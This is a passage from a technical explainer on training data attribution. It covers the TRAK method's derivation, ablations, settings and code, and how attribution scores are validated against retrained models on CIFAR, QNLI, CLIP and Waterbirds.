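2. Deleting example i upsets the balance. The remaining pulls add up to −(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ.
3. One Newton step from the old parameters gives an estimate of the new ones. It multiplies the leftover pull by the inverse of the curvature matrix for the remaining examples.
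4. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, rewrites that inverse in terms of the curvature matrix for all the examples. A single inversion then serves every deletion.

Multiplying the change in parameters by the target's compressed gradient φ(x) gives the change in its margin:

margin with i − margin without i ≈ φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

Each row of the matrix Φ is the compressed gradient of one training example. R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measure how sharply the loss curves at each example. The leverage hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ measures how much example i alone determines the fit in the direction of φᵢ. The constants b(z) don't need to be computed, because they don't appear in these formulas and TRAK takes the probabilities from the real network.

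Park and colleagues then drop R and the denominator, which leaves the score for one model:

score(x, i) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

The first factor, φ(x), describes how the target's margin responds to changes in the parameters, and φᵢ is the direction in which training on example i moves them. The inverse matrix between them reduces movement in directions that many training gradients share, as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. The last factor is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the training example's correct class. When that probability is close to one, the example has almost no loss left to reduce, so training on it barely changes the parameters. Replacing the Hessian in an influence function with a common approximation, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, gives the same formula.

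Park and colleagues removed or restored factors one at a time to see which ones matter, using CIFAR-2 (the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10) and k = 2,000. They evaluated each version by its linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of retrained models.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as above | 0.499 |
| With the denominator restored | 0.499 |
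| With R restored | 0.403 |
| With both restored | 0.430 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix accounts for most of TRAK's advantage over plain gradient products such as TracIn's. The case for dropping R is weaker, because the derivation includes R and the only reason to omit it is that the scores predict better without it. Park and colleagues tested the method mainly on CIFAR-2 while designing it, so dropping R may suit that dataset particularly well. They suggest that restoring the dropped terms may help on tasks other than classification.

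### A calculation with four training examples

Suppose k is 2 and the training set has four examples. The target's compressed gradient is (1, 0).

| Example | Compressed gradient | 1 − p | Plain product with target | After the inverse matrix | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

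The matrix ΦᵀΦ holds the sums of products of the gradient entries. Three examples have a 1 in the first entry, two have a 1 in the second, and one has both, so

ΦᵀΦ = [3 1; 1 2] and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ = (1/5) [2 −1; −1 3],

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying the target (1, 0) by the inverse gives (0.4, −0.2). The inner product of this vector with each training gradient gives the fifth column, and multiplying by 1 − p gives the scores.

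Plain gradient products score examples 1, 2 and 4 as equally helpful and example 3 as irrelevant. With the inverse matrix included, example 4 scores half as much as examples 1 and 2 because its gradient also points in the second direction. Example 3 becomes harmful, although its gradient is orthogonal to the target's. Training on it raises the second parameter, which also raises the margin of example 4. Example 4 then raises the first parameter less, and the target's margin drops because it depends only on that parameter.

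Examples 1 and 2 have identical gradients, so their scores differ only because of the probability factor. The network gives example 1 a probability of 0.9, so example 1's score is a fifth of example 2's.

In this example, dropping R and the denominator makes TRAK's scores much smaller. The full formula gives 0.27, 2.33, −1.47 and 1.47, which have the same signs and order as before but are 7 to 15 times as large. (Using only four examples exaggerates the leverage, and these invented pulls don't balance as they would in a finished training run.) A TRAK score of 0.20 therefore does not mean that removing the example would lower the margin by 0.20. The scores are useful for ranking training examples and predicting which subsets give higher outputs, but estimating the size of an effect requires calibrating them against retrained models.

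### Averaging over models trained on random halves

The scores from a single network depend partly on its random seed, so TRAK trains M models, each on a different random subset of the training set, usually half of it, and averages their results. Retraining on the full set with new seeds would reduce the seed noise just as well, but using subsets also makes the individual contributions of near-identical photographs easier to detect, because some subsets contain only one of them.

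TRAK uses a different random matrix P for each model, then computes gradients for the whole training set, including the half that the model was not trained on. The leave-one-out formula applies only to examples the model was trained on, but Park and colleagues found that scoring all the examples worked slightly better.

The averaging itself has a twist. For each model, TRAK separates the probabilities from the rest of the formula, averages the two parts across models, and multiplies the averages:

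τ(x) = [ (1/M) Σₘ φₘ(x)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹Φₘᵀ ] · [ (1/M) Σₘ Qₘ ].

Qₘ is the diagonal matrix of the values 1 − pᵢ under model m, and τ(x) is the target's attribution vector, with one entry per training example. Park and colleagues introduced this order of operations mainly for numerical stability. It also raised the LDS on CIFAR-2 to 0.499, from 0.416 when they averaged the finished scores.

Multiplying the two parts of the formula for each model and then averaging can give quite a different number from averaging each part across models and then multiplying, as TRAK does. Suppose that for one training image 1 − p is 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, while the rest of the formula gives 0.2 and 0.8. Each model's score is 0.16, so the average is also 0.16, but the product of the separate averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets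 Right and Wrong*, point out that the gap depends on how the two parts vary together across models, and that training more models does not generally close it.

A third option is to average the kernels (the tables of inner products between gradients) and then compute one set of scores from the result. This did much worse, with an LDS of 0.120. Park and colleagues conclude that a collection of separate regressions describes the network better than any single regression.

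### Soft-thresholding small scores

Ilyas and colleagues found with datamodels that most test images depend on only a few training images, so many of the small scores are likely to be noise. The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ (unrelated to the ridge constant above), stopping at zero. With λ = 0.05, the four scores in the example become 0, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.05.

In principle, one tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the highest LDS on the models already trained. Park and colleagues simplified this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by keeping the same number of non-zero scores for every target. For ImageNet they kept 1,000, because each class has about 1,300 training images. Thresholding helped on these two datasets but not on the two-class ones, CIFAR-2 and QNLI (a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question). Park and colleagues suspect that with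 more classes, each prediction depends on a smaller part of the training set.

When looking for dataset bias, it is safer to keep the unthresholded scores as well. A training image that slightly lowers the margin of every waterbird on a land background could fall below the threshold for each target and disappear from the matrix, even though it has a real effect on the group's average. Averaging the scores before discarding small values avoids this. Waterbirds also has only two classes, so the ablations give no reason to expect thresholding to help there.

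### Choosing the projection size and the number of models

Apart from the threshold, TRAK has two settings, k and M. Park and colleagues used these projection sizes:

| Dataset | Training examples | k | k as a share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 15,000 | about 1% |

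A larger k preserves the gradients better but does not always give better scores. On CIFAR-2, the LDS first rose with k and then fell. Park and colleagues think that a small projection regularises the regression by preventing it from fitting accidental details of the gradients.

The extreme case shows why such an effect could help. If k equals n and Φ has an inverse, then Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the identity matrix. For a target taken from the training set, every score except the target's own would be zero, so similar images would get no credit. If k is greater than n, the inverse does not exist without a ridge term. The condition from Hu and colleagues describes when projected scores match the unprojected, unregularised ones, but in a very large network those may not be the scores we want.

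The best k increased with the number of models, so the two should be increased together. For Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, a k of 2,048 would be a reasonable starting point. That is 43% of the number of training images, close to the share used for the CIFAR datasets, though there is no theoretical reason to prefer that share.

On CIFAR-2, increasing the number of models from one to 100 raised TRAK's LDS from 0.096 to about 0.5. Training 100 networks takes a lot of computation, so Park and colleagues looked for substitutes. In one test on CIFAR-10 networks, with k = 4,000, they kept the total at 100 sets of parameters but took several checkpoints from each training run instead of only the last.

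| Separate training runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Five training runs were nearly as good as 100 and used a twentieth of the training compute. I would still prefer at least ten for auditing a dataset, because five runs include only five random seeds and five random halves of the training data, no matter how many checkpoints each run saves.

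Stopping training early saves computation but makes the scores less accurate. With 100 models and k = 1,000, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.100 after one epoch (one pass through the data), 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten, 0.293 after 15 and 0.308 after 25. Stopping after 15 epochs instead of 25 cuts training computation by 40% and lowers the LDS by 0.015.

Using only the last layer's gradients reduces the computation but makes TRAK's scores much less accurate. With 100 models, it lowered the LDS from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI.

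### Memory and code

For a network with 10 million parameters, the gradients of 50,000 training images would take up about a terabyte at two bytes per number. Compressing each gradient to 20,000 numbers reduces this to 2 gigabytes per model, or 200 gigabytes for 100 models. Inverting a 20,000 by 20,000 matrix is routine on current hardware.

The random matrix can take up more memory than the gradients it compresses. For 300 million parameters and a k of only 1,024, it would need over a terabyte. TRAK's code avoids storing the matrix by generating each entry on the graphics processor when it is needed. A fixed seed lets the code produce the same entry again later. On the hardware Park and colleagues used, this was more than 200 times as fast as generating the matrix in blocks. *Under the Influence* (2026), which uses models with around 100 million parameters, saves memory by projecting each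 layer's gradients separately and building each layer's projection from two small matrices. It also rescales the gradients to equal length after adjusting them for curvature, so its scores reflect only how well two gradients align.

The official library divides the work into two stages. The first computes and compresses the training gradients, and the second scores the targets. Here is an outline for Waterbirds, with the scoring loop from the TRAK repository:

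```python
traker = TRAKer(model=model, task='image_classification',
                train_set_size=4795, proj_dim=2048)

# Stage 1: training gradients, for each trained model
for m, checkpoint in enumerate(checkpoints):
    traker.load_checkpoint(checkpoint, model_id=m)
    for batch in train_loader:
        traker.featurize(batch=batch, num_samples=len(batch[0]))
traker.finalize_features()

# Stage 2: scores for the targets
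for m, checkpoint in enumerate(checkpoints):
    traker.start_scoring_checkpoint(exp_name='test',
                                    checkpoint=checkpoint,
                                    model_id=m,
                                    num_targets=n_targets)
    for batch in target_loader:
        traker.score(batch=batch, num_samples=len(batch[0]))
scores = traker.finalize_scores(exp_name='test')
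```

The user trains the models on random halves beforehand, but the training loader still has to supply all 4,795 images. TRAK's *Quickstart* also requires the loader to keep them in the same order every time. The library stores gradients by position, so a shuffling loader would attach scores to the wrong images without triggering an error message.

TRAK's *API reference* lists defaults of 2,048 for k, 16-bit numbers and a ridge term of zero. The results on projection are a reason to consider a small positive ridge term, which makes the inversion more stable and lowers the k that the theory requires.

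Total running time is roughly M times the time needed to train one model and compute its gradients. Park and colleagues give a running time of about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors for BERT-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, on QNLI.

### How much error each step adds

Tong and colleagues compared TRAK's score with the exact leave-one-out effect and worked out how the error from each step grows with the size of the problem. They considered two extremes. The target is either the training example whose effect they measure, so the effect should be large, or unrelated to the training data, so the effect should be small.

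The results depend on three quantities: n, the number of training examples; d, the number of parameters; and B, the length of the vector of true parameters. The researchers expect B to be much larger than 1 in a big model. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Target is the training example | Target is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
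| Error from the leave-one-out formula | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/d) | (B/n) × √(k/d) |

The leave-one-out formula's error is smaller than the effect it estimates by a factor of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 examples. Linearising, however, can introduce an error as large as the effect itself. The linearised effect of a strongly related example is still about B times that of an unrelated one, so TRAK can separate the influential examples from the rest even if it gets the sizes of their effects and their ranking wrong.

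Projection can erase this separation because it shrinks the large scores more than the small ones. After projection, the ratio of large scores to small ones is about B√(k/d). If B is 10, the ratio falls from 10 without projection to 5 when k is a quarter of d, and to 1 when k is a hundredth of d. At a ratio of 1, an influential example scores about the same as an unrelated one. To avoid this, k has to be much larger than d/B².

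A simulation with three classes and 200 parameters followed the same pattern. Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the effects in the related case by the 95th percentile in the unrelated case, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects, 1.49 after linearising, and still 1.49 after applying the leave-one-out formula. Projection lowered it to 1.42 when k was 75% of d, 1.11 at 50%, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

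The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. They also assume that the data come from a model of the same kind as the one being trained, and that the loss is well behaved near a single best solution. The image networks in the ablations have far more parameters than examples, so the theorems don't apply to them. Tong and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10. They also sketch an argument that the effect of projection would carry over to larger models with a ridge term, but leave a full proof for later work.

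The condition on k also doesn't give a usable number for a real network, because nobody knows B. Averaging finished scores over M models would relax the condition, so that M × k rather than k has to be much larger than d/B². Tong and colleagues do not show the same gain for TRAK's own averaging method, although that method did better in the CIFAR-2 ablation. The practical way to choose k is to compute scores for several values of k and compare them with the outputs of retrained models.

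## Checking the scores against retrained models

Attribution scores predict how a model would have turned out with different training data, so checking them means training models on different data and comparing the results with the predictions. Looking through the highest-scoring images is quicker, but two images can look alike without one affecting the model's response to the other. Retraining with one example left out at a time is too slow and noisy to be a good test. Researchers therefore often train many models, each on a random half of the training set, and check whether the scores predict which halves give a target example a higher margin.

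### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues call the result of this test the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They compute it in five steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each containing half the examples.
2. Train five models on each subset and average the target's margin over the five.
3. For each subset, add up the target's attribution scores for the examples in it.
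4. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 average margins.
5. Do the same for 2,000 targets, using the same 500 models, and average the correlations.

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which replaces each value with its position in the ordering. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

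Take the scores 0.04, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.10 from the four-example TRAK calculation, and suppose that retraining on four subsets gives the margins below.

| Examples in the subset | Predicted sum | Rank | Retrained margin (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.06 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.30 | 4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |

The scores put the top two subsets in the wrong order, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

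With only four subsets, a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orderings give at least 0.8, so random scores would reach it one time in six. With 100 subsets and random scores, the correlation for a single target would mostly fall between −0.2 and 0.2. Averaging over 2,000 targets narrows that range further, but less than it would if the targets were independent, because they all share the same models.

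The check often takes longer than computing the scores. Judging by the times Park and colleagues report, training 500 models takes about four hours for CIFAR-10 and six days for ImageNet on one A100 graphics processor. But the same models can be used to test any number of methods and targets. They should be separate from any models used to compute the scores or to choose the projection size or threshold. Otherwise the LDS partly measures how well those choices fit one set of models.

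### Results on standard benchmarks

Park and colleagues published these comparisons with TRAK in 2023. Each cell gives the LDS and the computing time on one A100.

| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions (LiSSA) | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 minutes) | 0.056 (1 hour) | 0.037 (14 days) | 0.199 (42 hours) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (11 hours) | 0.077 (5 hours) | 0.114 (12 days) | 0.344 (122 days) |
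| ImageNet | 0.188 (2 days) | 0.008 (1 hour) | 0.037 (over 69 days) | 0.145 (1 year) |

TRAK used 20, 10 and 100 models on the three datasets, while datamodels used 5,000, 20,000 and 30,000. With enough additional models, datamodels can outperform TRAK.

The table is a little unfair to influence functions. Park and colleagues computed them from the last layer's gradients only, because adding more layers made the algorithm diverge or run out of memory. TRAK's LDS falls by more than half under the same restriction. The comparison shows that TRAK was better than the influence functions people could run at the time, but it doesn't establish that TRAK's formula is better.

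Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison with *dattri*, a software library with a built-in benchmark. They trained 100 models per setting, each on a random half of the data, and used 50 to compute scores and the other 50 to compute the LDS. The settings included logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, a larger network on CIFAR-2, and generators of piano music and Shakespearean text.

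On logistic regression, most versions of influence functions did best, and TRAK with 10 or 50 models did about as well. On the small neural network, TRAK with 50 models had the highest LDS. On the CIFAR-2 network and the two generators, only TRAK with several models scored clearly above zero, while influence functions exceeded the time or memory budget.

Deng and colleagues also retrained the digit models 5,000 times, leaving out a different example each time. Several methods predicted these leave-one-out effects well for logistic regression, but none did for the neural network. The failure is weak evidence against the methods, since random variation between training runs could explain it.

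Later papers report much higher scores, but their tests differ too much to allow a ranking. MAGIC's scores of 0.96 and 0.97, for example, come from removing only 1% of the data in a single fixed run. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) uses 100 random subsets to test AirRep, a model trained to produce attribution scores. AirRep had the highest LDS on all four language datasets, ahead of LoGra, a strong gradient-based method. *Daunce* (2025) uses 2,000 random halves and 10,000 targets, but computes every method's scores from a single model, which leaves out the averaging that accounts for most of TRAK's accuracy. Comparing two LDS figures requires checking the share of data removed, the number of models behind the scores and the number of models per subset.

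### Noise from random seeds

A target's margin differs between two retrained models partly because of the subsets and partly because of the seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* compares the two using a ratio λ, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. If a test averages R models per subset, then

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

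This formula is for ordinary correlation, but it also works well for rank correlation when the outputs are roughly normally distributed, as they were in most of the paper's tests. The table gives the median λ over targets, then the highest correlation that perfect scores could reach under the formula.

| Dataset | λ | 1 model per subset | 5 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
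| WikiText-2 (with GPT-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, random seeds account for 77% of the variance between single models, so a method that predicted average behaviour perfectly would score only 0.48 if just one model were trained on each subset.

Noise lowers every method's score on a dataset by about the same factor, so it barely changes their order. But the factor differs between datasets, which distorts comparisons between them. If Park and colleagues' models were as noisy as these, TRAK's score without noise would rise from 0.271 to about 0.35 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.416 to 0.42 on QNLI. About half the measured gap between the datasets would then come from seed noise.

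With at least two models per subset, the noise is easy to correct for. Suppose there are two models per subset (R = 2), the measured correlation is 0.25, the subset averages have a variance of 2.7, and the variance between seeds is 3.4. Averaging two models halves the seed variance to 1.7, so real differences between subsets account for the remaining 1.0. The corrected correlation is 0.25 × √(2.7/1.0) = 0.41. On CIFAR-10, averaging 20 seeds without this correction still left some bias, and the correction removed much of it with two seeds.

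Using few subsets also lowers the LDS. For weak correlations, the average loss is about 20% with four subsets and 1% with 100. The paper removes this bias by combining Spearman's ρ with Kendall's τ:

corrected ρ = ((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2),

where M is the number of subsets. When the researchers tested TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. For Waterbirds, 32 random halves with two models on each would therefore be a sensible first check, at 64 training runs instead of 500.

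The attribution scores contain noise too, since they depend on which models produced them. Let c be the noise variance in one model's predicted sums divided by the variance of the underlying signal. The LDS from averaging E models' scores then follows from the LDS for K models:

LDS(E) = LDS(K) × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E)).

If c is 8 and two models give an LDS of 0.15, ten should give 0.25, and adding more would never raise it above 0.34. Such forecasts came within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. They usually needed scores from only two models, though TRAK's noisier scores needed five on CIFAR-10. Someone with a low LDS can use the formula to decide whether to train more models or change the method.

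Seed noise is an even bigger problem when the test uses only one retrained model. Suppose someone deletes ten images, retrains once and finds that the duck's margin has fallen by 0.5. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a fall of 0.5 could easily be due to the seed. It would take about 32 runs with the images and 32 without for an average fall of 0.5 to be twice its standard error. Fixing all the randomness avoids this problem but tests only that one training run.

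### What a high LDS can hide

An average LDS can be high even if the scores fail on the targets that matter. If 90% of targets have a correlation of 0.45 and the other 10% have a correlation of −0.05, the average is still 0.40. When Park and colleagues plotted the LDS of individual CIFAR-2 images, TRAK generally did better on the images where datamodels did better, so some predictions seem harder to trace whatever the method.

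An audit of Waterbirds should report the LDS separately for each of the four groups. It should also test the group averages, because claims about dataset bias depend more on these averages than on the scores for any single image. This can be done by adding up the averaged scores for each training subset and comparing the sums with the group's average margins under models retrained on those subsets.

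Testing on random halves is also a poor check of how well a method predicts the effect of deleting a few chosen examples. Suppose 20 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds each raise a target's margin by 0.05, and the other 4,775 each raise or lower it by 0.005. Deleting the 20 would lower the margin by 1. Across random halves, however, each image contributes variance in proportion to the square of its effect, so the 20 account for only 30% of the variance. A method that scored the other 4,775 images perfectly and gave these 20 a score of zero would still reach a correlation of about 0.84.

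Random halves barely change the balance between groups either. A random half of Waterbirds contains on average 28 of the 56 waterbirds over land, and almost always between 17 and 39. Someone investigating bias may want to know what removing all the landbirds over water would do, but none of the 100 subsets will come close to removing them all.

Park and colleagues have some evidence, though only from random removals, that TRAK's scores are also informative about models trained on more than half of the data. They computed scores from models trained on half of CIFAR-2 and tested them on models trained on three quarters of it. Targets with a high LDS on the half-size subsets also tended to have a high LDS on the larger ones. LDS was lower overall on the larger subsets, which Park and colleagues attribute to training only one model per subset.

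LDS compares only ranks, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Fitting a straight line that predicts the retrained margins from the predicted sums gives an estimate of an effect's size. In the four-subset example, the slope is 2.6, so a predicted change of 0.10 corresponds to a margin change of about 0.26. This calibration also comes from random halves and may not hold for other removals.

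A low LDS can mean that adding up scores is the wrong way to predict the output, even if the scores are accurate. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example in which a language model learns facts through fine-tuning. A linear formula fitted to retrained models explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, while a formula that allows for joint effects explained 67%.

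Two methods can also disagree about individual examples even if both predict fairly well how models trained on subsets of the data will behave. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues compared TRAK scores from 100 models with datamodel scores for the training images to which the datamodels gave non-zero weight. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and zero for TracIn. Even 0.26 is low if the goal is to name the ten images behind a prediction.

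### Removing chosen examples

A targeted-removal test deletes the training examples that a method ranks highest for a target, retrains the model, and measures the effect on that target. It needs two comparisons. Deleting the same number of random examples shows how much effect any deletion of that size would have, and deleting the examples most similar to the target shows whether attribution adds anything to an ordinary similarity search.

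Park and colleagues ran such a test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Deleting the examples with the highest TRAK scores lowered the normalised similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36. Deleting the pair's nearest neighbours, as measured with CLIP, lowered it by 0.11, and deleting the examples with the highest TracIn scores had no significant effect.

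In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) used a stricter version of this check for classifiers. They picked 100 test images that the model classified correctly, deleted the top-ranked training images for each one, retrained from scratch and recorded whether the prediction became wrong. They deleted only training images from the test image's class, because some methods favour that class and could otherwise beat random deletion just by making it rarer.

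On CIFAR-10, TRAK caused almost as many errors as the paper's own methods, which choose examples by how much they reduce uncertainty about the target. On a dataset of clothing images, the paper's methods caused considerably more errors than the other methods, of which an EK-FAC influence function came closest.

For Waterbirds, a removal test could follow these steps:

1. Choose the targets, the number of images to delete and the class to delete them from before retraining anything.
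2. For each target, prepare three training sets: one without the highest-scoring images, one without random images of the same class, and one without the target's nearest neighbours of that class in the network's last hidden layer.
3. Train several models on each of these sets and on the full training set, using the same seeds for all four.
4. Compare the average changes in margin with each other and with the calibrated predictions.
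5. Repeat with a few other numbers of deleted images.

Margins are more informative here than a count of new errors, because a prediction that was barely correct can flip after a tiny change. The random images should also match the chosen ones in background. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of these particular images from the effect of having fewer images of birds over water.

Tailor and colleagues averaged TRAK scores over 500 CIFAR-10 test images and trained a new model on only the 500 highest-scoring training images. Its accuracy was 15.7%, compared with 30.8% for a model trained on 500 random images. Much of the shortfall came from an uneven mix of classes, and setting a quota for each class greatly improved the selections.

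### Influence and relevance

Some researchers test whether a method retrieves examples they already know to be relevant. Tailor and colleagues planted such examples in CIFAR-10 by stamping a small black-and-white pattern on 1% of the training images and changing their labels. Each class had its own pattern and 50 altered images. The trained model then misclassified nearly every test image that carried a pattern, and the method had to find the 50 training images responsible.

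A simple similarity search on the network's internal features put 98.5% of the responsible images in its top 50, compared with 0.9% for TRAK and 1.1% for random selection. TRAK had to work from one trained model here, but it also did so in the CIFAR-10 removal test, where it did well. The planted pattern also suits similarity search because it gives all the responsible images an obvious feature in common. Even so, the results show that a method can do well on removal tests and still fail to find a known cause.

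A method can also do better in retraining tests than in other tests. Park and colleagues traced facts that a language model had learned from a set of short texts. They compared TRAK with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 was much better at finding the texts that annotators had marked as stating the fact. But retraining the model without the texts TRAK scored highest lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts BM25 ranked highest and 12% for the annotated texts. The model had evidently learned many of the facts from texts that don't state them directly.

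*Under the Influence* tests relevance more carefully, using influence functions on language models trained from scratch. The researchers split the training sentences into those with a chosen property and those without it. They then trained one model on all the sentences and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong because, apart from chance variation between runs, the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

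The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. In one pattern, "the boy hurt himself" is correct and "the boy hurt herself" is not. The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

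On average, influence was higher for sentences with the property, but the share in the top ten varied widely. For the models trained on the most text, that share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts, it was at most 35%. BM25 did worse on most of these tests, but it scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where matching the word is enough. Among the influence functions, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent, and plain gradient similarity was always the weakest.

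Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still related to the question. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably as a side effect of the method. The researchers blame the rescaling of all gradients to the same length.

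These percentages don't measure how often influence functions are wrong, because a sentence without the property may still have helped. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain without the sentences each method retrieved, but their experiment removed every sentence with the property. They also used only one seed and did not test TRAK or MAGIC. Still, the results give another reason not to rely on the top-ranked examples alone to infer which feature mattered.

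### Warning signs

Any of these is a reason to distrust a set of scores or the test behind it:

- **The LDS is close to zero for every target.** Check first for a bug, such as a training loader that shuffles the images.
- **The LDS is much lower for the group under investigation than for the rest.**
- **Scores from two separate sets of models give different top-ranked images.**
- **Deleting random images of the same class and background has about the same effect as deleting the top-ranked ones.**
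- **Deleting the target's nearest neighbours has a larger effect.** A similarity search would then have been more useful than attribution.
- **The measured effects of deletions are far from the calibrated predictions, or have the opposite sign.**
- **The evidence for an effect comes from one retrained model.**
- **The models used for the check also helped to compute the scores or choose the settings.**

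## Reading the examples behind one prediction

The attribution vector for a target has a score for every training example, so the reader starts by sorting the scores. The examples that helped most come first, those that hurt most come last, and a great many in between have scores near zero. The reader then has to decide how much of the list to look at and how much to conclude from it.

### The two ends of the list

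On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest datamodel weights, positive or negative, usually look like the target image. Most of those with positive weights belong to the target's class, and most of those with negative weights belong to other classes. For a cat in an unusual pose, the largest positive weights might go to similar cats and the largest negative weights to dogs in the same pose.

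Park and colleagues give a text example of the same pattern, from the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The target question is about the musical genre of the group Lindisfarne. The training example with the highest TRAK score has a question about the genre of music at a nightclub and is labeled "yes". The example with the lowest score has a question about which genre Madonna started out in and is labeled "no", though that label is debatable because the sentence describes her as starting out as a "disco diva".

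A strongly negative score can therefore have different causes. The dog in the cat's pose has the right label and probably helps the model recognise other dogs, while a mislabelled example teaches the model something false. When the model gets a target wrong, it makes sense to read the negative end of the list first and check the labels there. If the duck in the forest has many forest sparrows at the bottom of its list, the background may have caused the error, but if another duck labelled "landbird" is there, the wrong label is a simpler explanation.

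A training example can look similar to the target example and still have a negative score. For one image-caption pair in the CLIP experiment, the nearest neighbour in the model's features was a picture of a polar bear. A similarity search would have returned this picture as support for the prediction, but its TRAK score was negative.

The examples in the middle of the list matter little, at least on CIFAR-10. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 20 and 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero weight, the targets' margins hardly changed.

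### How far down to look

Comparing the scores with the target's margin helps estimate how many images the prediction depends on, which the length of a top-ten list doesn't show. If the margin is 1.2, the highest scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effects of removing images add up, then removing these four would lower the margin to −0.1 and flip the prediction. If the highest scores were all about 0.01, flipping it would take more than 100 images. The scores must be in the same units as the margin, so TRAK scores need calibration first.

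Ilyas and colleagues measured how many removals it takes. They define a target's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the average margin negative. Nobody can try every set, so they used datamodels to guide the search for 300 random CIFAR-10 test images:

1. Remove the k training images with the highest weights, for several values of k between 10 and 1,280.
2. Train 20 models on the remaining images and average the target's margin.
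3. Interpolate to find the k at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Increase that k by 20%, retrain, and check that the prediction flips.

The last step matters. Without the extra 20%, only 67% of the targets flipped, compared with 92% with it.

About half of the predictions flipped when the researchers removed a small set of training images chosen for each target. This set had fewer than 200 images (0.4% of the training set) according to the paper's introduction, but 250 or fewer according to its detailed results. Removing fewer than 100 images was enough for more than a quarter of the targets, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. These counts are upper bounds, because the search might have missed a smaller set that also works. When the researchers chose the images using influence functions, TracIn or feature similarity, they had to remove more than 600 per target to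 flip a fifth of the predictions.

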